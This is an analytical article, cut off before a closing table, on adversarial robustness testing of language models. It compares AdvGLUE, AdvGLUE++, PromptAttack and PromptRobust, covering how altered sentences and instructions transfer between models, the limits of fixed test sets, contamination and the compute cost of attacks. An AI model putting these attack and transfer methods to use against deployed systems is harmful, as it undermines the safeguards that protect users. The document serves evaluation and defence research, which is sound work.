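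Without the filter, Xu and colleagues found an ASR of 39.2% for AdvGLUE++ on GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 began with the 79.1% accuracy measured in *DecodingTrust*, that would leave it with a robust accuracy of about 48%. This roughly agrees with the results of Wang, Chen and colleagues, who also did not filter the samples and whose three figures for GPT-3.5 average 53%.

This leaves the success rate of faithful AdvGLUE++ samples uncertain. The filtered figure is too low because it includes restored originals, and the unfiltered figure includes alterations that may have changed the correct answer. The low scores in the first table are therefore weak evidence about whether samples built against Alpaca or Vicuna transfer to GPT-3.5.

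### Samples that language models wrote

Xu and colleagues' own results are the best evidence against a general claim that transfer is poor. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B write altered sentences intended to fool themselves, and then tried those sentences on other models. These are the average ASRs across the tasks, in percent:

| Samples written by | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | BERT | RoBERTa |
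|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.91 | 73.84 | 48.34 (itself) | 36.89 | 34.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.82 (itself) | no reliable figure | 38.15 | 28.47 | 25.32 |

Samples written against GPT-3.5 fooled both Llama 2 models more often than they fooled GPT-3.5. They fooled Llama 2 7B 64.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the samples Llama 2 7B wrote itself.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker but still substantial. Llama 2 7B's samples had an ASR of 38.2% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's own samples, also written without examples of altered sentences, reached 42.5%, only about four points more. When GPT-3.5 was given examples, its samples reached 48.3%.

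Xu and colleagues also report results for Llama 2 7B's samples on Llama 2 13B, with an average of 63.20%. The table above omits these results because the figures in all six columns match those for the samples Llama 2 13B generated itself, which is almost certainly a copying error.

These transfer rates are high partly because each attack had nine chances. The writing model followed nine different instructions to produce nine versions of each sentence, and Xu and colleagues counted a success if any version fooled the new target. If each version had an independent 10% chance of fooling the target, at least one would succeed 61% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 0.61$. The chances are not really independent, because some sentences are easier to attack than others, but extra attempts still raise the rate. AdvGLUE, by contrast, scores each altered sentence separately.

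Taking the best of nine also means choosing the sample after seeing the new target's answers, which adapts the test slightly to that model, although the search for new wording has already finished. A tester could get the same result from a fixed set by storing all nine versions of each sentence and giving a model credit only if it answered every one correctly. This would follow the worst-case definition of robustness more closely than testing one version per sentence.

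None of these experiments shows how Llama 2 would respond to nine harmless changes made at random. *PromptRobust* found that Llama 2 13B answered only 15% of QNLI questions and 23% of QQP questions correctly with unaltered instructions. Those scores are below chance, though different prompts might have improved them. A model that does a task so poorly may change its answer after almost any disturbance, so some of the apparent transfer to Llama 2 could be due to this instability.

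### Altered instructions carried between models

The *PromptRobust* team altered the instruction in a prompt and left the test sentences alone, so one bad alteration could lower a model's score on an entire task. They measured the drop relative to the original score:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

They took the instructions that had done the most damage to one model and gave them to another. BERT-ATTACK was generally their most effective method, and its average drops were as follows:

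| Target | Attacked directly | Instructions from ChatGPT | From Flan-T5 | From UL2 | From Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34% | n/a | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| Flan-T5 (large) | 21% | 5% | n/a | 5% | 5% |
| UL2 | 16% | 8% | 11% | n/a | 3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 84% | 8% | −139% | −70% | n/a |

Instructions altered to mislead the large version of Flan-T5, an open Google model with only 0.8 billion parameters, kept about half their effect when used on ChatGPT. This suggests that a small open model, which takes little compute to run, can sometimes serve as a surrogate. Most other combinations of source and target model kept much less of the effect. The performance drops also varied so widely between tasks and prompts that the standard deviation usually exceeded the average.

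The negative numbers mean that Vicuna did better with the altered instructions. Its ordinary scores were so low, at 21% on SST-2 and 13% on MNLI, that a lucky change could produce a large relative gain. For example, a rise from 20% to 48% would count as a drop of −140%. These figures reflect Vicuna's trouble with the original instructions more than they reflect transfer.

PromptRobust considered a direct search against GPT-4 too expensive and tested the model only with instructions built against ChatGPT. GPT-4's performance dropped by 8% on average, compared with 18% for ChatGPT. The paper warns that GPT-4 may look robust only because the instructions transferred poorly. A direct search might have found more failures.

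Another test combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE's altered sentences. When TextFooler altered the instructions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 10.7%, with 2% on SST-2 and zero on RTE. Random guessing would get about half of the SST-2 and RTE questions right, so GPT-4 probably wasn't giving one of the permitted answers. Some altered instructions no longer made sense. Human evaluators rejected one that asked the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful". A model that fails after such an instruction may still have understood the review.

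### What makes a sample transfer

An altered sentence can fool two models when both rely on the same clue. For example, if both treat "bad" as the main sign of a negative review, disguising that word may mislead both. Models trained on similar text should share more of these clues, so shared training data is a natural explanation for why samples built against one model can fool another.

There is only thin evidence that shared training data helps samples transfer between models. Alpaca learned from GPT-3.5's output, and of the three AdvGLUE++ surrogates, its samples left GPT-3.5 with the lowest accuracy, 49.2%. But Vicuna's samples were almost as effective, leaving GPT-3.5 with 50.4%. StableVicuna is Vicuna with further training, yet its samples left GPT-3.5 with 59.7%. The surrogates also differ in size and in the number of samples built against each, and Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't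 vary the training data alone.

Llama 2 provides a rough check on whether models are especially vulnerable to samples built against others in the same family. All three AdvGLUE++ surrogates come from the original LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor, so Llama 2 should do particularly badly on AdvGLUE++ if family resemblance matters a great deal. In Xu and colleagues' results, filtered AdvGLUE++ samples fooled Llama 2 7B 1.47 times as often as they fooled GPT-3.5. The ratio was the same for AdvGLUE, whose surrogates were BERT-type models. Llama 2 7B seems to be the weaker model on both sets, with no sign of an additional family effect. The comparison is far from controlled, however, and the ratio varies widely between tasks.

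Researchers have properly tested some causes of transfer, but on much smaller models. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) compared classifiers that differed in one respect at a time, measuring how many adversarial samples built against one classifier fooled another. As a baseline, it also measured transfer between two copies of each classifier trained from different random starting points. It subtracted this baseline from the other results because some classifiers are easier to fool than others.

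The way a classifier splits text into tokens affected transfer most, followed by its architecture, its type of word representation and its capacity. This order was the same for every attack method and dataset tested.

Tokenisation could matter for large language models too. Suppose one model splits the typo "bsad" into "bs" and "ad", while another splits it into "b" and "sad". The second model still receives a negative word, so the typo may not hide the sentiment from it. This might explain why TextBugger's typos had so little effect on GPT-4, but GPT-4 could also be good at reading typos. None of the large language model experiments described here changed only the tokeniser.

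The size of the alteration also affects how well samples transfer. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes a search that penalises changes in meaning. Relaxing the penalty produced more aggressive changes and samples that transferred better to other models. The paper also reports that converting the altered tokens to ordinary text and tokenising it again seldom stopped a sample from working. Heavier changes improve transfer but make samples less faithful to the original text, and this trade-off may account for some of AdvGLUE++'s effectiveness before filtering.

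Fine-tuning may also affect robustness. BERT and RoBERTa were less vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to samples that language models wrote. GPT-3.5's samples had average ASRs of 34% to 37% against the two classifiers and 48% against GPT-3.5 itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of labelled examples of each task makes these classifiers more robust than a model that only receives a prompt, but they did not test this. On SST-2, however, GPT-3.5's samples fooled the fine-tuned BERT slightly more often than they fooled GPT-3.5 (78.4% compared with 75.2%).

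The BERT-type models also did comparatively well only because the samples were built using large language models. On AdvGLUE, whose searches targeted BERT-type models, the best fine-tuned model lost more than twice as many points as GPT-3.5. Each kind of model looks weaker on samples built using that kind of model, so neither comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

More direct evidence comes from classifiers given adversarial training, which means training on disturbed inputs. This reduced the average ASR of Llama 2 7B's samples on BERT from 28.5% to 24.6%, but barely changed RoBERTa's result. *PromptRobust* compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that the chat version coped better with altered instructions on SST-2. That supports a benefit from fine-tuning in general, but not the specific claim about training on one task.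 *PromptRobust* also speculates that some models may have memorised test data during training, which would let them answer correctly despite an alteration.

Stronger models usually resist transferred samples better. GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE and on all three parts of AdvGLUE++, and AdvGLUE fooled GPT-3.5 less often than either Llama 2 model. However, size alone doesn't reliably predict robustness. PromptRobust compared the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 and found that the smaller ones sometimes did better with altered instructions. Flan-T5, the smallest model in its main comparison, had an average drop of 13%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT.

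### Results for newer models

Researchers were still using both sets in 2025. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (May 2025) lists them as standard tests, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to examine language models compressed to save memory and computation.

In the broadest of these efforts, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) used their testing platform, *aiXamine*, to assess more than 50 models with over 40 tests, including 576 items from AdvGLUE and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. They name GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as susceptible to adversarial attacks, and report that "ChatGPT-4" struggled with some of the items based on MNLI. This suggests that altered text still caused errors in models newer than GPT-3.5, but they measured only accuracy on the altered items. MNLI was already one of the harder tasks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before any alteration, so a low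 score there doesn't show how many answers the alterations changed.

No AdvGLUE results were found for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which reason at length before answering, although some may exist. The closest evidence is an experiment by Xu and colleagues. When they prompted GPT-3.5 to reason step by step about SST-2 reviews, the ASR of its own samples rose from 77% to 86%. Models trained to reason could behave quite differently from a 2023 model that was only prompted to.

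## What can a score on a fixed adversarial set tell you?

GPT-4 scored 78.2% on AdvGLUE, so it answered about a fifth of the items incorrectly. It may not be robust even on the items it answered correctly, because other alterations of the same sentences might have fooled it.

### Why the score is a lower bound

Let $S(x)$ be the versions of input $x$ in a fixed set. If they all keep their original label, they are part of $B(x)$, the set of all permitted alterations. The worst result in part of a collection can't be worse than the worst result in the whole, so for the $N$ inputs that the set covers:

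$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\tilde{x}\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})\neq y_i]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})\neq y_i]$$

The left side is the share of inputs on which the set reveals a failure, and the right side is the share on which the model is not robust. A fixed set therefore gives a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is, or equivalently an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

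Testing more inputs does not fix this. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average error, but an adversarial test underestimates the worst-case error. Closing that gap requires better alterations to the inputs.

The gap can be very large. Uesato and colleagues tested an image classifier that used a second network to clean up each image before labelling it. It kept 75% accuracy on adversarial images built against the same classifier without the clean-up step. When they searched directly against the whole system, its accuracy fell to 0%. The gap can also be small. Another classifier, trained on adversarial images, scored 47% under one direct search, and a different kind of search found new failures on only 0.2% of images. These were image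 classifiers, so the results don't show how large the gap is for GPT-4 on AdvGLUE.

The bound also applies only to the inputs in the set. AdvGLUE excludes most of the samples that its searches produced, and it contains no searched sample for a source sentence that resisted every attack. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 sentences, keeps altered versions of 200, and finds that the target model fails on 100 of those. The failure rate on the set is 50%, but the tester has proved a weakness on only 10% of the original sentences. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anything from 10% upwards.

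### Two models with the same score

Suppose four film reviews each have three permitted alterations: a typo, a synonym and a paraphrase. A tester builds a fixed set by attacking a surrogate model that is weak on typos, so the set contains only the versions with typos. Models A and B both label the original reviews correctly. The table shows which models mislabel each altered version.

| Review | Typo (in the fixed set) | Synonym | Paraphrase |
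|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | neither | neither |
| 2 | neither | B | neither |
| 3 | neither | neither | B |
| 4 | neither | neither | neither |

On the fixed set, A and B both have a robust accuracy of 75%. A search aimed at A finds nothing new, so A's robust accuracy stays at 75%. A search aimed at B also finds the synonym for review 2 and the paraphrase for review 3, which lowers B's robust accuracy to 25%.

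A fixed set can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model C fails only on the typos in reviews 1 and 2. It scores 50% on the fixed set, below B's 75%, but C is robust on two reviews and B is robust on only one.

Model B's results also show why the method of combining attacks matters. Each type of alteration fools B on one review in four, so listing results by attack would suggest a worst-case error rate of 25%. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommends finding the worst result for each input before averaging, which gives 75%. AdvGLUE does not do this, although its SST-2 test items include 1,262 altered versions of at most 872 sentences, so some source sentences must appear more than once.

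A search run against the target model also gives only a lower bound on the number of failures. If the tester tried typos and synonyms on B but not paraphrases, they would find failures on two reviews and miss the one on review 3.

### Items chosen because a model failed on them

Most of AdvGLUE's items had to fool all three surrogate models, so the surrogates would score zero on those items however robust they were in general. This makes any comparison between the surrogates and another family of models unfair.

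For example, suppose models X and Y each fail on 20% of a large pool of altered sentences, and half of the sentences that fool X also fool Y. If a tester keeps only the sentences that fooled X, then X scores 0% and Y scores 50%, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full pool. If the tester keeps only the sentences that fooled Y, the scores are reversed.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of bias on four English datasets, including MNLI. The researchers used an algorithm called AFLite to remove easy questions from the test data. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removes the test questions that enough of these classifiers answer correctly, and repeats. The researchers filtered the data with each of 18 models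 in turn, and tested separately trained versions of all 18 on each filtered set.

Stronger filtering models made the test harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI data, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. One likely reason is that scores on MNLI and a similar dataset were so close together that a few answers could move a model several places.

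Models did especially badly on data that their own base model had filtered. None of the 18 rose in the ranking, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in ANLI, one of the sources of AdvGLUE's human-written items. The people who wrote ANLI's second and third rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance.

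AFLite selects unaltered questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in AdvGLUE. Some of the AdvGLUE results are what selection bias would produce. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, which Wang and colleagues trained afresh for the test, had the largest and third-largest drops from their GLUE scores among the six standard models. T5, which has a different design, scored one point below RoBERTa-Large on GLUE but almost seven points above it on AdvGLUE. However, ELECTRA-Large had the second-largest drop although it was not a surrogate, and RoBERTa-Large ranked fourth on both tests.

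Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to this kind of selection for two reasons. A new model can reach the top of the ranking by making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes just as many. Filtering also removes questions that test skills the filtering model already has. If BERT handles negation well, for instance, few questions about negation will survive, and a newer model's weakness there may go unnoticed. AdvGLUE's selected items are therefore poorly suited to finding weaknesses that GPT-4 has and BERT lacks.

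Selection is easier to defend for finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar model than for ranking several models. If testers can't query the target, Goodfellow suggests choosing the version of each input that fools the most models in a large group, because that version is more likely to fool the target too. AdvGLUE used much the same logic, but with a small group of closely related models. Phang and colleagues suggest that a more diverse group might also reduce the bias, although filtering would take much more computation.

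### Test items in the training data

A model may already have seen some of the test sentences during training. AdvGLUE's source sentences come from GLUE's development sets, which are public and include the answers. Many of the sentences were also on the web before GLUE existed.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, and looked for exact copies of GLUE's test inputs. C4 contained 11.0% of the SST-2 sentences, about 15% of the MNLI premises and 53.6% of the QNLI sentences, which come from Wikipedia. It contained only 1.8% of the QNLI questions. The matches do not include the correct labels, so a model trained on C4 would have seen the text without learning the labels from it.

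Some of AdvGLUE's source material also overlaps with one model's training text. *GLaM* (2021) describes a Google language model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and counts the test examples that share a sequence of words with the training text. The count includes 152 of the 277 development pairs in RTE, all of which AdvGLUE's builders used as source material, and 962 of 1,000 pairs from the first round of ANLI. This measure is broad, because a pair counts even if only part of it appeared in the training text.

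*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports from researchers who had looked for test data in training collections and models. GLUE is listed for C4, three other large text collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used different methods, and a dataset is listed if they found any part of it. No reports were found of AdvGLUE's altered sentences appearing in training data.

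It is unclear how much this exposure matters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch, with and without leaked test data from SST-2 and three other datasets. The leaked data improved its scores on all the tasks. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a substantial effect from deliberately adding complete test sets late in training, but suggests that such heavy leakage is unlikely in practice. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) found no evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination in several public models, including Llama 2.

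Contamination could raise or lower an attack success rate (ASR). A model that has memorised the answer to an original sentence may recognise the altered version and get it right, which lowers the ASR. But memorisation may also help the model answer an original that it would otherwise have got wrong. If it then fails on the altered version, that item counts as a successful attack, which raises the ASR.

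AdvGLUE's hidden test set gives some protection against contamination, since most of its altered sentences are not public. The protection is weaker for private models, because testing them requires sending the items to the company's systems. *DecodingTrust* did this to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the items, but Sainz and colleagues note that contamination can also happen when a company fine-tunes a model after release.

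### The prompt is part of the test

AdvGLUE has fixed sentences and correct labels but no fixed instructions, because Wang and colleagues designed it for fine-tuned classifiers, which don't need instructions. A prompted model's score therefore also depends on the prompt the tester chooses. For example, Llama 2 7B's results on MNLI varied widely with the prompt.

Different prompts may also explain part of the 11-point gap between GPT-4's AdvGLUE scores in *DecodingTrust* and *PromptRobust*, although the two teams may have used different items or versions of GPT-4.

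The lower bound therefore holds for a particular prompt. If GPT-4 labels an altered review wrongly, the tester has found a weakness in GPT-4 with that instruction, and a clearer instruction might remove it. Comparing two models on the same prompt can still be unfair, because the wording may suit one of them better. A small difference between models is more convincing if it appears with several prompts.

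### What fixed sets do well

The main advantage of a fixed set is that every model answers the same questions, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose model A gets 720 of 1,000 items right and model B gets 700. On 60 of the items, only one model is right, A on 40 and B on 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If each model had instead answered its own random sample of 1,000 items, a gap of at least 20 would happen by chance about a third of the time.

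An adaptive test can start with the same source sentences for each model, which keeps some of the advantage of a fixed set, but its results can also depend on the tester's skill. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive tests. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful adjustment for each defence. A fixed set needs no such adjustment, so another team can repeat the test with the same items and prompt.

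Fixed sets also take little compute to run, and people can check the labels in advance. In AdvGLUE, a randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority on 85% to 92% of the filtered items, depending on the task. A score should therefore be compared with roughly that level, not with 100%.

The set still has to be large enough to detect small improvements. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples. AdvGLUE's full test set is about that size, but its RTE section has only 304 items, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way at 80% accuracy.

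These strengths make a fixed set a useful first check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on a related security problem, also treats non-adaptive tests as a useful baseline. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls passing such a test "necessary but not sufficient". In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive tests fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. Static tests can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

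Bowman and Dahl suggest that researchers use a conventional, non-adversarial benchmark for frequent checks and hold occasional competitions to see how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each system.

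## What does a robustness test cost, and where does the cost fall?

A robustness test can cost money and computation at three points. Construction cost covers building the test set once, including the searches, filtering and human checks. Running cost covers giving the finished set to a model and collecting its answers. Retargeting cost covers searching for new adversarial samples for each new model. A tester who uses a fixed set incurs only the running cost, because someone else has built the set. An adaptive test incurs the retargeting cost for every model.

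Xu and colleagues criticize the amount of computation needed to construct AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. They also call it prohibitive to retarget them by running the same searches directly on GPT-3.5. Neither criticism concerns running a model on an existing set.

### The published comparison

The first preprint of the PromptAttack paper had no cost figures. The version that appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 includes these estimates:

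| | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time per data point | 50 seconds | 330 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPU memory | 16 GB | 105 GB | none given (uses OpenAI's API) |

The API is the interface customers use to send text to OpenAI's models. The AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ figures are for RTX A5000 graphics cards, which have 24 GB of memory each, so 105 GB would take five cards. By these estimates, PromptAttack is 25 times as fast as AdvGLUE and 165 times as fast as AdvGLUE++.

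Xu and colleagues don't explain how they made the estimates or what counts as a data point. The definition of a data point matters a lot for AdvGLUE++, which has 42,017 samples built from a little over 4,000 source sentences. At 330 seconds per data point, the work would take about 16 days if a data point is a source sentence, but about 160 days if it is a finished sample.

The two-second figure is also unclear. The full version of PromptAttack uses GPT-3.5 to write nine altered versions of a sentence and then to classify the original and all nine, which takes up to 19 calls. If they ran one after another, each would have to finish in about a tenth of a second. The estimate is probably for only one altered version, or for many calls running at once.

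### What the comparison leaves out

The table compares the cost of building AdvGLUE with the cost of using PromptAttack. But a tester in 2024 didn't need to build AdvGLUE, because Wang and colleagues had built it in 2021. Running one of its items on GPT-3.5 takes one call per prompt, compared with up to 19 for PromptAttack. PromptAttack therefore costs more for someone who only wants to run an existing set.

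The figures are not comparable even as measures of the work needed to construct the tests. The 50 and 330 seconds measure computing time on the tester's own graphics cards. The two seconds measure the tester's wait for OpenAI's machines, whose work the table doesn't count. Outsiders can't calculate that work exactly, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size. Xu and colleagues also ran PromptAttack on downloaded copies of Llama 2, where they could have measured time and memory in the same way for a fairer comparison, but they don't report those figures.

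The table also omits human labour, which was a large part of the effort of building AdvGLUE. On SST-2, human reviewers checked about 22 word-level samples for every 10 that passed. With five reviewers per sample, each sample that passed took about 11 judgements. The number was at least 16 on MNLI. Assuming 15 seconds per judgement, 11 judgements take nearly three minutes, more than three times the 50 seconds in the table.

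Including this labour makes AdvGLUE look more expensive to build, but it makes adaptive tests look more expensive too. People check a fixed set only once, but they must check an adaptive test again for every model because it produces new sentences each time. At the same speed, five judgements on each of 4,978 new sentences would take about 100 hours per model. PromptAttack avoids this work by using an automatic fidelity filter, which can't establish that the original label is still correct.

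### Counting the computation

Counting operations instead of seconds makes it easier to compare tests that run on different machines. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that the choice of graphics card, software and batch size can change the running time by orders of magnitude without changing the number of FLOPs.

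For a model with $N$ parameters that reads or writes $T$ tokens, the usual approximation is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2NT$$

The factor of 2 comes from each parameter taking part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule and adds $4NT$ when a method also needs gradients, which brings the total for training to about $6NT$.

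Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters reads 4,978 items, the size of AdvGLUE's hidden test set, and each item is 100 tokens long including the instruction. The running cost is

$$2 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times 4{,}978 \times 100 \approx 7\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

A modern data-centre GPU might sustain $4\times10^{14}$ FLOPs a second on a well-organised job. At that speed, the whole set would take about three minutes, and generating one-word answers would add almost nothing to that time.

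If the tester searches for new adversarial samples against the same model, with 1,000 queries per item, the computation rises to about $7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, or two days. A thousand queries is a generous but realistic allowance. TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words, so five such searches, one for each attack method in AdvGLUE++, would use 830. Howe and colleagues allowed up to 1,280 calls per input for their simplest baseline, which tries random additions. A single search of 166 queries per item would take eight hours.

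If a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, each query involves 2,100 tokens instead of 100, which multiplies both costs by 21.

| Task | Calls per item | FLOPs | Time | Time with 2,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed set | 1 | $7.0\times10^{16}$ | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Write and test nine versions, as in PromptAttack | 19 | $1.6\times10^{18}$ | 1.1 hours | 20 hours |
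| Search against the target | 1,000 | $7.0\times10^{19}$ | 2 days | 6 weeks |

The PromptAttack row is based on an assumed 150 tokens for each request for an altered sentence and its reply combined. On that assumption, PromptAttack uses about 23 times as much computation as running a fixed set, but only about a fortieth as much as the search. The reduction comes from making 19 calls per item instead of 1,000, and would be the same if the tester ran the model on their own hardware. This reduction is a better argument for PromptAttack than the two-second figure.

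All the times in this table are likely to be too low. A model writes one token at a time, which often leaves much of the GPU idle, so reasoning takes longer than the FLOP count suggests. Searches can also be inefficient. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 queries to BERT-Large, which has 0.34 billion parameters, should take about a fifth of a second, but Xu and colleagues estimate 50 seconds per data point for AdvGLUE. Their estimate is for an RTX A5000, which is slower than the GPU assumed here, and AdvGLUE used several attack methods and three surrogates. Even so, the gap suggests that real searches can take much longer than this arithmetic predicts. If a search against the 70-billion-parameter model ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, it would take almost three weeks.

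### Which cost is the problem?

The complaint about cost applies best to retargeting. Even with long reasoning, running a fixed set takes a thousandth of the computation of the search in the table. Building a set can take a lot of time, but many testers share the benefit. The *aiXamine* team ran AdvGLUE++ on more than 50 models. Divided among 50 models, the estimated construction time is between eight hours and three days per model.

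Building a fixed set against small surrogates also takes much less computation than searching against a large target. BERT-Large has about 1/200 of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model, so each query takes about 1/200 of the computation. This saving is a large part of the appeal of fixed sets.

Whether retargeting is prohibitive depends on who does it. Howe and colleagues estimate that all but the smallest of the open Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about $4.4\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, or 63,000 times as many as the search. A developer could easily repeat such a search for each new model. For a university group with a few graphics cards, it would be a serious commitment, and a group using an API would have to pay for about 500 million tokens instead of 500,000.

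With a private model, limited access may be a bigger obstacle than computation. These searches need confidence scores or gradients, and more computing power can't supply them if the provider returns only text.

### More compute finds more failures

A budget other than the example's 1,000 queries would give a different attack success rate (ASR). Howe and colleagues studied this effect on six classification tasks, including spam detection and IMDB film reviews. They tested fine-tuned classifiers from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They altered inputs by adding a short string of tokens. The design of two tasks guaranteed that this didn't change the correct answer, and for the other four the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

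The ASR rose smoothly as they spent more computation on each input. To describe the trend, they fitted straight lines to the relation

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the ASR, $\kappa$ is the computation spent, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a particular model, task and method. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Raising the ASR from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. If $a$ is 1, those two steps multiply the computation needed by 9 and 11. If $a$ is 0.5, they multiply it by 81 and 121. Finding the last few failures can therefore take far more computation than finding the first half.

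The search also needs more computation as models become more robust. On the spam task, a search that used a millionth of a Pythia model's training computation on each email succeeded about 50% of the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, a search with the same amount of computation succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, a millionth of the training computation is about $2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs per email, which is close to the $1.4\times10^{16}$ per item in the two-day search above.

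Larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, one method fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a 6.7-billion-parameter classifier was easier to fool than one with 124 million parameters. Attacking a larger model always took more FLOPs, because every method has to query the model. Larger Pythia models also needed more attempts to reach a given attack success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers.

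The position of the alteration also affects how much compute a test needs. A model can store its calculations for text it has already processed, so a tester who changes only the end of an input can reuse most of them. Changing the beginning makes the model recalculate everything after it. Alterations at the start took so much more compute that Howe and colleagues ran that experiment with only one random seed. They also corrected for a bug in their code that sometimes undercounted the FLOPs for the largest Pythia model, so it makes sense to report the number of queries alongside any FLOP count.

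### Risk-compute curves

The ASR depends on the budget, so a single figure doesn't fully describe a model's robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose plotting attack success against computation instead, which they call compute-aware evaluation. They developed it to test whether models comply with harmful requests, but the same measurements work for wrong answers to harmless inputs.

A tester makes up to $\lambda$ attempts on each of $n$ inputs and stops working on an input after the first success. The risk is the share of inputs on which the tester has succeeded by then:

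$$\hat{R}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{input } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ attempts}]$$

The average computation spent per input is

$$\bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_n}{n}$$

where $K_i$ is the total cost in FLOPs of the attempts on input $i$. It covers every attempt up to and including the first success, or all $\lambda$ attempts if none succeeds. The risk-compute curve plots $\hat{R}$ against $\bar{C}$ as $\lambda$ increases.

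Suppose a tester makes up to four attempts to alter each of ten film reviews, and each attempt costs one unit of computation.

| Attempts allowed | Reviews misclassified | Risk | Average computation per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 60% | 2.9 |

The average rises by less than one unit each time because the tester has already finished with some of the reviews.

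Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which the tester first succeeds on half the inputs:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \geq 0.5\}$$

In the example it is 2.4 units. If the risk never reaches 50%, the value is infinite. The other number, average efficiency (AE), takes account of the whole curve:

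$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar{C}(\lambda_{\max})}\int_{\lambda=1}^{\lambda_{\max}} \hat{R}\; d\bar{C}$$

For the ten reviews, the area under the curve is 0.785, and dividing by 2.9 gives an AE of 0.27. However, this formula doesn't measure efficiency, because if every attempt took five times as much computation, the area and the total computation would both be five times larger and AE would still be 0.27. The published results are in units of risk per TFLOP (a trillion FLOPs), so the calculation behind them seems to divide by computation a second time. That version does penalise methods that use more computation.

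### What the curves add to success rates

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with several methods, allowing up to ten attempts per request. These are the results for a gradient-based method, which needs access to the model's parameters, and for a template-based method, which does not:

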